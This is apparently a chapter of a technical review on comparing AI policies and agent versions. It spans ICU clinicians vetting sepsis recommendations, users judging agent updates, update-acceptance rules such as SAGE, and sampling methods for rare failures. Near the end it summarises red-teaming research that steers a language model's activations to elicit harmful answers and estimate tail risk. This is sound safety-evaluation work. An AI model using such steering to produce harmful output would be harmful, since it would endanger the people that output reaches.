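These reviews depend on doctors recognising a bad recommendation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin. Each physician treated six sepsis patients, choosing doses for each before seeing an AI recommendation. Four of the recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

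Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 50 of a policy's 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about 42 of them and 276 of the 950 safe ones, so only 13% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. A doctor's objection is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the policy is flawed. The 83% may be too high for real policies, because the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe doses extreme.

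The screen also offered explanations, including how much better the recommended dose's Q-value was than the alternatives'. Eye tracking of 19 physicians showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but when a recommendation was unsafe they didn't look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart more often. They seem to have recognised the extreme doses directly, which would be harder with a subtle error.

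In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied harder cases. Their AI system improved on doctors' decisions for 6,928 past patients overall, but did significantly worse on complex ones. They gave its advice to 228 US critical care physicians for six complex decisions. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have given 31.8%. Those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think a weak recommendation made physicians reconsider their own assessment. If so, a disagreement can be useful to a doctor even when the policy is wrong.

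Both experiments asked doctors to treat a patient, not to look for flaws in a policy. A test of a policy should probably ask reviewers for their own choice first, so that the recommendation doesn't influence it. *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift* did this with a physiotherapist, who chose an action in each of 72 stroke-rehabilitation cases before seeing the system's choice. With only one reviewer, though, we can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the system's errors or that person's habits.

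Developers can also use clinicians' objections to improve the policy. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that clinicians are wrong when they depart from a learned policy, and proposes training the system on cases where clinicians overrule it. But the results from Festor and colleagues suggest that a system trained on every objection would also learn to avoid many safe treatments.

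### Changing practice in a few places

A learned policy is easier to review if it departs from current practice in only a few kinds of case. Disagreements can be quite concentrated. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, for example, 57% of the disagreements between the policy and the physicians were about whether to prescribe statins as well. In *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) train the new policy to differ from the current one as little as possible.

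They begin by defining a diverging state, which has to meet two conditions:

- Actions: the two policies' most probable actions differ, or they are the same but their probabilities differ by more than a threshold.
- Next states: the most probable next states differ, or they are the same but their probabilities differ by more than a second threshold.

The second condition excludes choices that don't affect what happens next. The thresholds handle policies that act at random. If doctors give fluids 90% of the time and the new policy gives them 60% of the time, both give fluids more often than not, but the gap of 0.3 exceeds a threshold of 0.2. Two identical random policies never diverge under this definition.

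Like the method of van der Waa and colleagues, this one can miss a rare but serious risk because it uses only the most probable next state. Suppose one drug leaves 99% of patients stable and causes cardiac arrest in 1%, while another leaves 91% stable and causes cardiac arrest in 9%. "Stable" is the most probable next state for both drugs, and its probability differs by 0.08 between them. With a threshold of 0.1, this isn't a diverging state, although the second drug is nine times as likely to cause cardiac arrest.

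The program then groups the states where the policies diverge into regions that a simple rule can describe, such as "blood pressure is low and the patient has already received fluids". For each region, the explanation lists what the new and current policies do and whether the change makes the outcomes the user cares about better or worse. If the estimate is too uncertain, the explanation lists the difference in outcomes as unknown, which is sensible when the only evidence is hospital records.

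To keep this list short, Yao and colleagues give the new policy a budget for changes. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the new policy takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) the reward for doing so. C(s, a) is 0 if a is the current policy's most probable action in s, and 1 otherwise. The problem is then to

maximise the sum of x(s, a) × R(s, a)

subject to: the sum of x(s, a) × C(s, a) ≤ κ

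κ is the budget, the expected number of changed actions per run. Further constraints make x consistent with how the environment behaves and allow only one action in each state. A standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs can find the best policy if the number of states is small. For continuous problems, Yao and colleagues start from several candidate policies and treat each diverging region as one state.

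The budget limits how often the policy departs from current practice, not how long the explanation is. One new rule that applies at ten successive steps of every patient's stay uses 10 units of the budget. Ten separate exceptions that each affect one patient in ten use only 1 unit altogether, but take ten times as long to describe. Counting the regions would be a better way to keep the explanation short.

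Yao and colleagues tested the method on an 11-state problem and a navigation task in a small square. Raising the budget produced a series of policies from the current one to the best possible. Ordinary policy iteration, which keeps switching to whichever action gains the most, found only some of these policies in the first problem and only the best possible one in the second. The best possible policy in the navigation task needed three changes. With a budget of two changes, the policy earned less reward but spent more time in an area where the user wanted to stay, so a user might well prefer it. The method has not yet been tested on patients' data or with users.

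Similar descriptions are possible for real treatment policies. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* divides the states of patients with low blood pressure into 19 regions. Vasopressors, with or without fluids, were the clinicians' most common treatment in 10 regions, while the learned policies tended to recommend them in only 7 or 8. A doctor can consider two or three such differences one by one.

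### A list of changes or the whole policy?

A short list of changes helps only if people find it easier to use than a complete description. In the maze experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, contrastive decision trees, which gave Bob's action only where it differed from Alice's, never did significantly better than complete trees, though a list of changes might still be worth giving in some cases.

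Each participant answered eight questions, one for each kind of tree in each of four size combinations. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large trees had nine or ten. After each answer, participants rated how hard the question was.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster with | Easier with | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
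| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The contrastive tree scored higher only when it was by far the smaller of the two, but an experiment with 51 people could easily have missed a real advantage of that size. The sample was also unusually capable, because 36 of the 87 people who signed up were excluded for failing the practice questions.

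The experiment is a good reason to show people the complete policy if it fits on a page. It is weaker evidence about a sepsis policy with 750 states, because nobody could take in a complete description of it. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrasts to do better relative to the complete description as that description gets longer.

How well readers know the baseline also matters. Halfway through the contrastive questions, 98% of participants could still apply Alice's rule, so they probably hadn't forgotten it. The extra work was in looking up "same as Alice" and then working out what she would do. Doctors know current practice far better than the participants knew Alice's rule, but the sepsis records show that doctors often disagree about what current practice is. An explanation for doctors should therefore name both treatments, as the lists by Yao and colleagues do. For example, doctors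 can understand "a vasopressor instead of more fluids" without looking anything up.

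## An agent before and after an update

Suppose a developer corrects car B each time it cuts in too close, then retrains it. The developer must now decide whether to replace the old version with the new one. Retraining may fix the overtaking but make something else worse, such as how the car behaves at junctions. The developer may not check for this, because people tend to expect their own feedback to have helped.

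In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested which kind of demonstration best helps people judge an update to an agent they have corrected.

### Five rounds of corrections

The agent moves around a small grid that contains coloured balls, lava and a goal. It gains 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It loses 2 points for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 70 steps. Participants learned these rules and played three practice games before they gave feedback.

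The researchers had already trained six policies with different rewards, so that some avoided lava more strongly than others, for example. Each participant went through five rounds:

1. The participant watched the current policy play a board and marked the actions they would have chosen differently.
2. From the policies similar to the current one, the program picked the one that agreed with most of the participant's corrections.
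3. The participant saw the old and new policies play side by side, and accepted or rejected the new one.

An "update" therefore meant switching to another finished policy. If a participant corrected the agent's action in four states, the program would propose a policy that chose the preferred action in three of them over a policy that chose it in only one.

The four groups differed in what they saw in the third step:

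| Group | People | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 69 | Only a notice that the agent had changed |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies on the board the participant had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both policies on one of 18 prepared boards |
| Largest difference | 73 | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most |

Solomon and colleagues recruited 308 people online and analysed 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. They warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. The group without a demonstration could not reject updates, so its results show the effect of accepting every update. In that group, 74% of updates raised the score on the board the participant had corrected, and 65% raised the average score over the 18 boards.

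### Which demonstration exposed harmful updates?

The researchers marked each choice both by which policy scored higher on the corrected board and by which had the higher average over the 18 boards.

Judged by the 18-board average, the largest-difference group chose correctly more often than the same-board group (p = 0.003), the random-board group (p < 0.0001) and the group that accepted everything (p < 0.0001). Nearly all of its advantage over the same-board group came from updates that made the policy worse, where 72.7% of its choices were correct, compared with 42.0% in the same-board group (p = 0.0002).

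Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, but the same-board group may have correctly judged what it saw. The program picks the policy that best fits corrections from a single board, so the new policy may do better there and worse elsewhere. For example, a participant corrects an agent that walks past a blue ball. The new policy collects that ball, but on other boards it walks through lava to reach blue balls. Someone shown only the first board sees a real improvement and accepts the update. In the group without a demonstration, at least 9% of updates must have been of this kind (74% − 65%).

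Showing people the same board was the better choice when they had to judge the update on that board. When the update helped there, 89.8% of choices in the same-board group were correct, compared with 77.7% in the largest-difference group (p = 0.004). Across all updates, however, the same-board group was not significantly more accurate on that board than people who accepted every update (p = 0.088).

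The statistical tests treat every choice as independent, although each person made up to five, so some of the p-values are probably too small. (The test statistic for the main comparison is 24,771. With one result per person, it could not exceed 62 × 73 = 4,526.) This matters less for harmful updates, because there seems to have been only about one per person. The published percentages and test statistic fit 56 correct choices out of 77 in one group and 29 out of 69 in the other. With so few cases, the true gap could be from about 15 to 46 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

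### Better agents, but no more satisfied users

The largest-difference group's final policies also scored well, averaging 9.77 points over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 for the group that accepted everything (p < 0.0001). The paper reports no significant difference from the same-board group, so it's unclear whether spotting more harmful updates led to better agents than replaying the same board did.

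Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play one more game, for a bonus that depended on the score. The largest-difference group let the agent play more often than the random-board group did (p = 0.02). The differences from the same-board group (p = 0.068) and the group without a demonstration (p = 0.078) were not significant, even though the researchers used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach.

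Handing over the game more often helps only if the agent is good. In the largest-difference group, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who played themselves (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference. But the right choice also depends on how well the person plays, and the analysis does not compare each person's score with their agent's. Most participants thought they were the better player. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equal skill, participants gave the agent an average rating of 3.64 in the largest-difference group and 3.13 in the same-board group.

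As in the Frogger experiment, satisfaction did not track accuracy. Average satisfaction was 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for a random board, with no significant differences. The same-board group even rated its demonstrations higher for showing how feedback had changed the agent (5.06 compared with 4.55, p = 0.042). That rating was fair, because the demonstrations did show the change, although they didn't show whether it was good in general.

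### Choosing the board requires knowing the reward

The program used the game's point values to find the board with the largest score difference, and the researchers used the same values to decide which answers were correct. A program that has these values can run both policies on all 18 boards and accept the one with the higher average score, without needing a person's opinion.

People are needed to judge an update when nobody has written down what they want, as with the car buyer who would give up a little safety for speed. But without written preferences, the program can't compute the score difference. It could look for the board where the two policies move most differently, but that board might show only a harmless detour. The study shows that people can judge an update well from one well-chosen board, but it doesn't show how to choose that board for a real user.

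A developer could have a language model judge which version did better, but the judge's standards may differ from the benchmark's. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of successive coding-agent configurations on 250 software problems. Three language models judged each pair, giving 60 comparisons. In eight of these, the judge's verdicts indicated that the new version was better, but the software tests could not establish this. On a set of customer-service tasks, one judge preferred the agent whose success rate was nine points lower, because the judge penalised a procedural habit of the other agent that the official reward ignored. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether customers mind the habit.

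### When the largest difference misleads

Even with the right reward, a single board can point the wrong way. Suppose policy A beats policy B by 1 point on 17 boards, because it reaches the goal ten steps sooner. On the eighteenth board, A gets stuck and wanders until its 70 steps run out, while B collects a blue and a green ball and finishes in 30 steps. B wins there by 6 points for the balls and 4 for the steps. The average difference is

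(17 × 1 − 10) / 18 = 0.39 points in A's favour

The board with the largest difference is the eighteenth, so the participant sees B win easily, chooses B, and gets the answer wrong. A board chosen at random would have had a 17 in 18 chance of showing A winning.

This can happen only if many small differences outweigh the largest one. It was probably uncommon in the study, because participants who mostly saw the wrong policy win would be unlikely to have judged 72.7% of harmful updates correctly. But six policies form only 15 pairs, each with one largest-difference board, so the result rests on at most 15 different match-ups. It would help to know how often the winner on that board was also better on average. The paper also doesn't say whether the program searched the same 18 boards that determined the correct answers. If it did, participants saw the board that counted most towards the average.

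A user who needs a robot that never gets stuck would be right to choose B, because the eighteenth board matters more to them than ten steps on the others. Random boards also have a weakness, because if an update changes the agent's behaviour on only 3 of 18 boards, a random board shows no change 83% of the time. A better demonstration would include the board where the new version gains most, the board where it loses most, and a count of how many boards each version wins.

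### Successive versions of language-model agents

Many current agents consist of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four methods that repeatedly rewrite an agent's harness in response to its past runs, while the model (GPT-5.4) stays the same. They applied each method to two harnesses, MiniSWE and Codex, and to two sets of tasks, 97 in banking customer service and 89 on the command line, which produced 16 new agents. They ran each new agent and its original version eight times on every task.

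Five of the 16 new agents had a lower average success rate than the original. All 16 gained some tasks and lost others, where a gained task is one that the new version solved at least once in eight runs and the old one never did. These are three of the agents whose average rose:

| Tasks | Method and harness | Average success before | After | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | AHE, MiniSWE | 27.4% | 32.9% | 15 | 4 |
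| Banking | HyperAgents, MiniSWE | 27.4% | 32.6% | 13 | 10 |
| Command line | HyperAgents, Codex | 69.9% | 72.6% | 2 | 5 |

The first two agents have almost the same average, but the second lost more than twice as many tasks. A bank that already relies on the old version would probably prefer the first. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) describes similar gains and losses in a web agent whose developers retrained the model itself. Each update in the first stage of training improved the results on 23 to 28 of 150 tasks and worsened them on 19 to 21.

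Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, because language-model agents don't act the same way on every run. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight runs. If we tested the same agent twice, with eight runs each time, the task would count as gained or lost 49% of the time. Wang and colleagues compared the first four runs with the last four and found that some of the overall changes on the banking tasks switched direction.

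To see how the agents' behaviour had changed, the researchers took tasks with large changes in success and compared a failed run of one version with a successful run of the other. Of the 13 improvements they examined, 7 came from better handling of files and of steps that depend on each other. Of the 9 declines, 4 came from getting details wrong, such as dates or the conditions of a bank product.

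Comparing a run of the old version with a run of the new one is close to a disagreement summary, but the evidence is weaker. Suppose the old version solves a task in 3 of 8 runs and the new one in 6. A failed old run and a successful new run will look different, but so would a failed and a successful run of the old version. The two runs also diverge from the first step, so a reader can't tell which difference affected the outcome. A developer could instead save the files and conversation at one point in a run, let each version continue from there several times, and compare the results.

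Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared coding agents on six habits, such as how many actions an agent takes and how often it runs tests. Among 60 pairs of agents whose success rates were within one percentage point, 58 differed on at least three habits. To account for chance, they also compared two halves of the same agent's runs, which differed on at least three habits only 0.8% of the time.

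They also compared successive releases on 110 shared tasks. GPT-5.4 took an average of 24.4 actions per task, and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8. A developer should check the settings before attributing such a change to the new model, because raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to extra high increased its average from 24.2 to 43.4 actions. Habit counts also don't show which differences matter, since an agent that takes half as many actions could be working more efficiently or skipping checks.

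The way cases are chosen can determine the conclusion in advance. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code with reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks from their company, Surge AI. On one benchmark of 113 tasks, the number it solved rose from 30 to 49. They then compared pairs of runs from before and after training. In one pair, the old version put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests, while the new version passed them all. Mehta and colleagues conclude that training taught the model to carry out the whole specification and protect existing behaviour. But they chose their examples from tasks that the old version had failed and the new one had passed, which could only show improvements. Reading the tasks that only the old version had passed would have been a better test, particularly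 of the claim about protecting existing behaviour.

### Rules for accepting an update

An agent that revises itself many times a day needs an automatic rule for accepting updates. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that edit their own written instructions. The usual rule accepts any edit that raises the average score on a set of test items. Across five benchmarks and four language models, edits accepted under this rule made the agent fail between 2.4% and 45.6% of the items it could already solve.

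SAGE, the replacement rule, runs the old and new versions on the same items and counts wins (w), which only the new version solves, and regressions (ℓ), which only the old one solves. It ignores the other items. In the simplest case, it calculates

p = probability of at least w heads in w + ℓ tosses of a fair coin

and accepts the edit only if p is below a threshold. With 5 wins and 3 regressions, p is 93/256 = 0.36, so the edit could easily be no better than the old version. With 8 wins and no regressions, p is 1/256 = 0.004. A developer can also make each regression count for more than a win and set a limit on the share of solved items that an edit may break.

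SAGE had a smaller share of broken items than the usual rule in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and model, and the same share in the other. Final scores rose in all 20, by 8.7 points on average, so SAGE must have accepted useful edits rather than simply rejecting every edit. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so with a threshold of 0.05, an agent that tries 20 worthless edits could have up to a 64% chance of accepting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the tests are independent.

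Counting wins ignores the size of each difference, which is the opposite weakness to showing the largest difference. In the 18-board example, A has 17 wins and 1 regression against B, which gives p = 0.00007. The p-value would be the same if A lost the eighteenth board by 1,000 points. SAGE is designed for tasks that an agent either solves or fails, and according to the paper, graded scores would need a different test.

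*Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) accepts a change to a robot's control system only if the average success rate rises and no task loses more than one success in five runs. This rule would catch a new version that fails completely on a task the old one solved, but with so few runs it can also reject harmless updates. If an unchanged agent succeeds half the time on a task and is tested in two independent sets of five runs, the second set will have at least two fewer successes than the first 17% of the time. The study had 22 tasks. If all of them were like this, at least one would drop that far 98% of the time, and the rule would reject almost every harmless update. The study used the same five random seeds for both versions, which reduces this problem if the runs then unfold in similar ways. Otherwise, protecting every task requires many more runs of each.

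## How a sampled comparison misses a rare divergence

All the comparisons so far depend on situations that came up in runs or records, so they can miss a rare divergence, which is a difference between two policies that shows only in states that ordinary runs seldom or never reach. Suppose cars C and D drive identically except when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, which happens in 1 in 1,000 simulated trips, or episodes. C brakes in time, but D doesn't and loses 1,000 points.

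### How many episodes does it take?

Let p be the chance that the pedestrian steps out in any one episode. The chance that this never happens in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, ten episodes have about a 1% chance of including such a pedestrian. Amitai and Amir used ten runs with each agent as leader, and those 20 episodes would have a 2% chance. In the other 98% of cases, a developer would find no difference between C and D. Even 1,000 episodes, which contain one such pedestrian on average, have only a 63% chance, because some sets of 1,000 contain two or three and others none. A 95% chance requires 2,995 episodes.

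The developer doesn't know p and has to estimate it after seeing no divergences. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which n samples would have had only a 5% chance of showing none, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n once n is above 30 or so. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced.

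| Episodes | Chance of seeing the pedestrian | Highest rate still plausible after seeing no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 95.0% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.03% |

After 20 episodes with no divergence, the cars could still differ on as many as one trip in seven. After 1,000, the limit is 0.3% of trips. If each divergence lost 1,000 points, that limit would allow an average loss of 3 points per episode. If each lost 100,000, it would allow an average loss of 300, because the rule limits only how often divergences happen.

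*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions also apply to comparing agents. If a program detects only half of the divergences, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. And if every episode uses one of the same 20 street layouts, 1,000 episodes may provide little more information than 20.

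### Why the average return is little help

D loses 1,000 points in 0.1% of episodes, so its average loss is 1 point per episode. The standard deviation of the loss is

√(1,000² × 0.001 × 0.999) = 31.6

The standard error of the average is 31.6 / √n, so n has to be about 4,000 for a loss of 1 point to equal two standard errors.

That figure assumes C and D face the same episodes, so all other variation in their scores cancels out. If they drive in separate episodes instead, and ordinary traffic gives each car's score a standard deviation of 50, the variance of the difference is 50² + 50² + 999, or about 6,000, and each car needs about 24,000 episodes.

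Even in the easier case, 4,000 episodes are enough only about half the time. They contain four of these pedestrians on average, and the measured loss reaches two standard errors only if at least four appear, which has a probability of 57%. A developer who compares the cars' actions needs only one of these pedestrians, and the chance that at least one appears is 98%. Comparing actions is therefore better than comparing scores, but it still takes thousands of episodes.

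### Separating how often from how much

The performance difference lemma splits a difference in average return into how often each disagreement occurs and how much it costs. It comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For two policies that always take the same action in the same state, and episodes of fixed length, we can write it as

return of D − return of C = sum over all states s of N(s) × [G(s, D's action) − G(s, C's action)]

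N(s) is the average number of times per episode that D visits state s, so it reflects D's visitation distribution. G(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and then letting C drive for the rest of the episode. This is the true average, not an agent's estimate. (The description of the state also has to include how much time is left.)

*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) proves it by handing decisions from C to D one at a time. D drives the first k steps of a trip and C drives the rest, so when k is 0, C drives all the way. Raising k by 1 gives D one more decision, and the average return changes by the expression in square brackets, averaged over the states where D makes that decision. When k reaches the length of the trip, D drives all the way, and the changes add up to the difference between the two cars' average returns.

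Where C and D choose the same action, the term in brackets is 0, so only states where they disagree contribute. The disagreement over the pedestrian contributes 0.001 × (−1,000) = −1. Suppose D also accelerates slightly harder than C at 50 steps of every episode and gains 0.02 points each time. That contributes 50 × 0.02 = 1, so the cars' average returns are equal. The harmless disagreement is 50,000 times as common as the fatal one, but changes the return by one 50,000th as much each time.

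*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) has a version of the lemma for policies that choose actions at random, which weights each action by the difference in its probability under the two policies. If D failed to brake for only one in ten of these pedestrians, its average loss would fall to 0.1 points.

A program could use the lemma to score disagreements. From each disagreement state, it would let D take one action, hand control to C until the end of the episode, and compare the return with what C earns alone from that state. With D as leader, these differences would add up, on average, to the gap in return between the two agents, so a developer could see how much of the gap a set of clips explains. The last-state score doesn't add up to the gap, because it stops after h steps and relies on the agents' own estimates. But the lemma's score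 requires running every branch to the end, and neither score can account for a pedestrian who never appeared in the sample.

### What more episodes cannot fix

With 10,000 episodes, the pedestrian will almost certainly turn up. Other divergences stay hidden however long the simulator runs.

One reason a sampled comparison can miss a rare divergence is that neither leader ever reaches the state where it occurs. Suppose C and D both avoid narrow streets because driving there is slow. Then neither car passes the parked van, whichever one leads. By the lemma, a state that D never visits adds nothing to the difference in return, so D's flaw doesn't lower its return in this simulator. It starts to do so when roadworks send both cars down the narrow street.

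Kakade and Langford found a similar problem in training, where the average return is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". In one of their examples, an agent moves along a chain of 50 states, and two of its three actions take it backwards. If it acts at random, it needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the end. They addressed this by restarting the agent from a wider spread of states. A developer can do the same in a comparison by placing both cars beside the van, but must first think of testing that situation.

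The consequences may also come after the h steps that each agent drives alone. Suppose D avoids the pedestrian by swerving over the kerb, which damages a tyre, and the tyre bursts 200 steps later. With h = 10, both paths end with a car driving normally. Later disagreements won't reveal the problem either if C and D would drive the damaged car in the same way. Q-values would reflect the burst only if the state includes the condition of the tyres and the agents have learned what it leads to. Raising h to 200 would include the burst, but also the effects of 199 later decisions.

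The simulator may lack the situation in which the agents diverge. If its pedestrians never step out from behind vans, p is 0 there, and a million episodes without a divergence are no evidence about real streets. Even if the simulator includes such pedestrians, the rule of three bounds the divergence rate only for the simulator's mix of situations. A developer who has ruled out rates above 1 in 10,000 in simulation has not ruled them out on a road where such pedestrians are ten times as common.

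Finally, the agents' values may be wrong, particularly in rare states, where the agents have had little experience to learn from. D hits the pedestrian because it doesn't expect a collision. C always brakes, so it may never have experienced one, and its value for the state afterwards may be little more than a guess. Suppose C gives 0.9 to having stopped and 0.8 to the state after the collision, while D gives 0.7 and 0.8. The importance score is

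|(0.9 + 0.7) − (0.8 + 0.8)| = 0

The program has found the fatal disagreement and ranked it last.

### Never sampled, or sampled but not shown

The program can record a disagreement and still leave it out of a five-clip video. Running more episodes can make this more likely. Suppose the disagreement over the pedestrian scores fairly high, but an error in the agents' values gives 1 in 25,000 harmless disagreements a higher score. With 50 harmless disagreements per episode, 1,000 episodes contain 50,000 of them, and about two score higher than the one over the pedestrian. In 10,000 episodes, about 20 do, and they can fill all five places, so the video may show none of the roughly ten times the pedestrian stepped out.

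Someone watching the video can't tell whether the pedestrian never appeared or came sixth in the ranking, and the developer's next step depends on which happened. If the disagreement is in the records, the developer can find it without another run by sorting them again by collisions or by distance to the nearest person. If the tyre burst too late to count, the developer can run longer branches from the stored disagreement state. But if no episode contained the pedestrian, ranking them again won't help, and the developer has to change which situations the simulator produces.

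A video should therefore come with the number of episodes the program ran and the number of disagreements it left out. Five clips chosen from 500,000 disagreements in 10,000 episodes are based on far more evidence than five clips chosen from 1,000 disagreements in 20 episodes.

### Making rare events common and correcting for it

Importance sampling changes the simulator so that rare situations come up often, then gives them less weight in the result. The hospital studies used the same idea to reweight patients whose treatment had already happened. Here, the developer can choose what to sample. The estimate of D's average loss is

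estimated loss = (1/n) × sum of w × loss over n episodes

The weight w is the episode's probability in the ordinary simulator divided by its probability in the altered one. Suppose the altered simulator sends a pedestrian out from behind the van in half of all episodes. Each of these gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and each of the others 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. If 50 of 100 episodes have the pedestrian, the estimate is

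(50 × 0.002 × 1,000 + 50 × 1.998 × 0) / 100 = 1

This is the true average loss. If 46 pedestrians appear instead of 50, the estimate is 0.92. After 100 episodes, the standard error is 0.1, compared with 3.2 in the ordinary simulator. The ordinary simulator would need about 100,000 episodes to be as precise.

The altered simulator must still be able to produce every situation in which the agent loses points. Suppose D also hits a cyclist in 1 episode in 5,000, but the developer, thinking only of pedestrians, has removed all cyclists. The estimate stays at 1 point and looks precise, although the true loss is higher. If the altered simulator instead makes cyclists 20 times rarer, each collision with one gets a weight of 20. The estimate is then correct on average, but most sets of runs contain no cyclist collision and give a figure that is too low. Running half the episodes in the ordinary simulator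 limits these errors, because no situation can then become more than twice as rare.

### Learning from weaker agents

All of this assumes the developer knows which situations to make common. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) that a program could learn this. They trained a neural network to predict, from an episode's starting conditions, how likely the agent was to fail. In a driving simulator, the starting conditions were the shape of the track, and a failure was hitting a wall. In another task, a simulated human body started in a random standing pose and failed if it fell over.

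The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples for training the predictor. After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often, and included each version's stage of training as an input. They already had these records, so they needed no new runs.

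To find a failure, the program drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. These are the median results for five agents in each task:

| Task | Random episodes to find a failure | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

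For the standing task, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Measuring how often an agent fails takes more work than finding one failure, because the program has to sample every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, running each starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A pose with a risk of 0.04 had a 20% chance of being run, and one with a risk of 0.0001 had a 1% chance. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for standing, and 750 instead of 11,000 for driving.

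They also tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the standing agent. With random episodes, 36 of the 50 never failed, so they could not tell which of those 36 was best. With the predictor, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one they could expect from random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the latest version would have been a poor choice.

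The method relies on the weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one. This is plausible if early versions of D hit pedestrians everywhere and the final version still hits them, but only beside vans. The similarity breaks down if D learned late in training to speed past parked vans to save time, because no earlier version would have had that habit. Uesato and colleagues also defined failure in advance, so their predictor would not detect a difference in preference. Comparing two agents requires searching for cases where only one of them fails.

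In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to language models, but create the weaker agent on purpose. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it more willing to give harmful answers, collect its answers, and weight each by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They can also mix some of the original model's word probabilities back in to make sure the altered model can produce everything the original can.

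Their results also show how two models can look alike in a small test. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the same 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, each model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them, and Qwen to 63.9%. Harmless-looking rewrites of a request changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A language model classifies the answers as harmful or not, so the estimates leave out any harmful answers it misses.

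### Forecasting what the test did not contain

Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability q that a query makes a model behave in an unwanted way. Even if no query in a test produces the behavior, some have a higher q than others. The researchers convert each q into a score, −log(−log q), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. If the points lie close to a straight line, the researchers extend it to estimate the highest q in a much larger set of queries.

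Suppose that 1 query in 100 scores above −2, and 1 in 1,000 above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the highest score by about 0.5. Converted back into probabilities, the forecast looks like this:

| Rarity of the query | Score | Probability of the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
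| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

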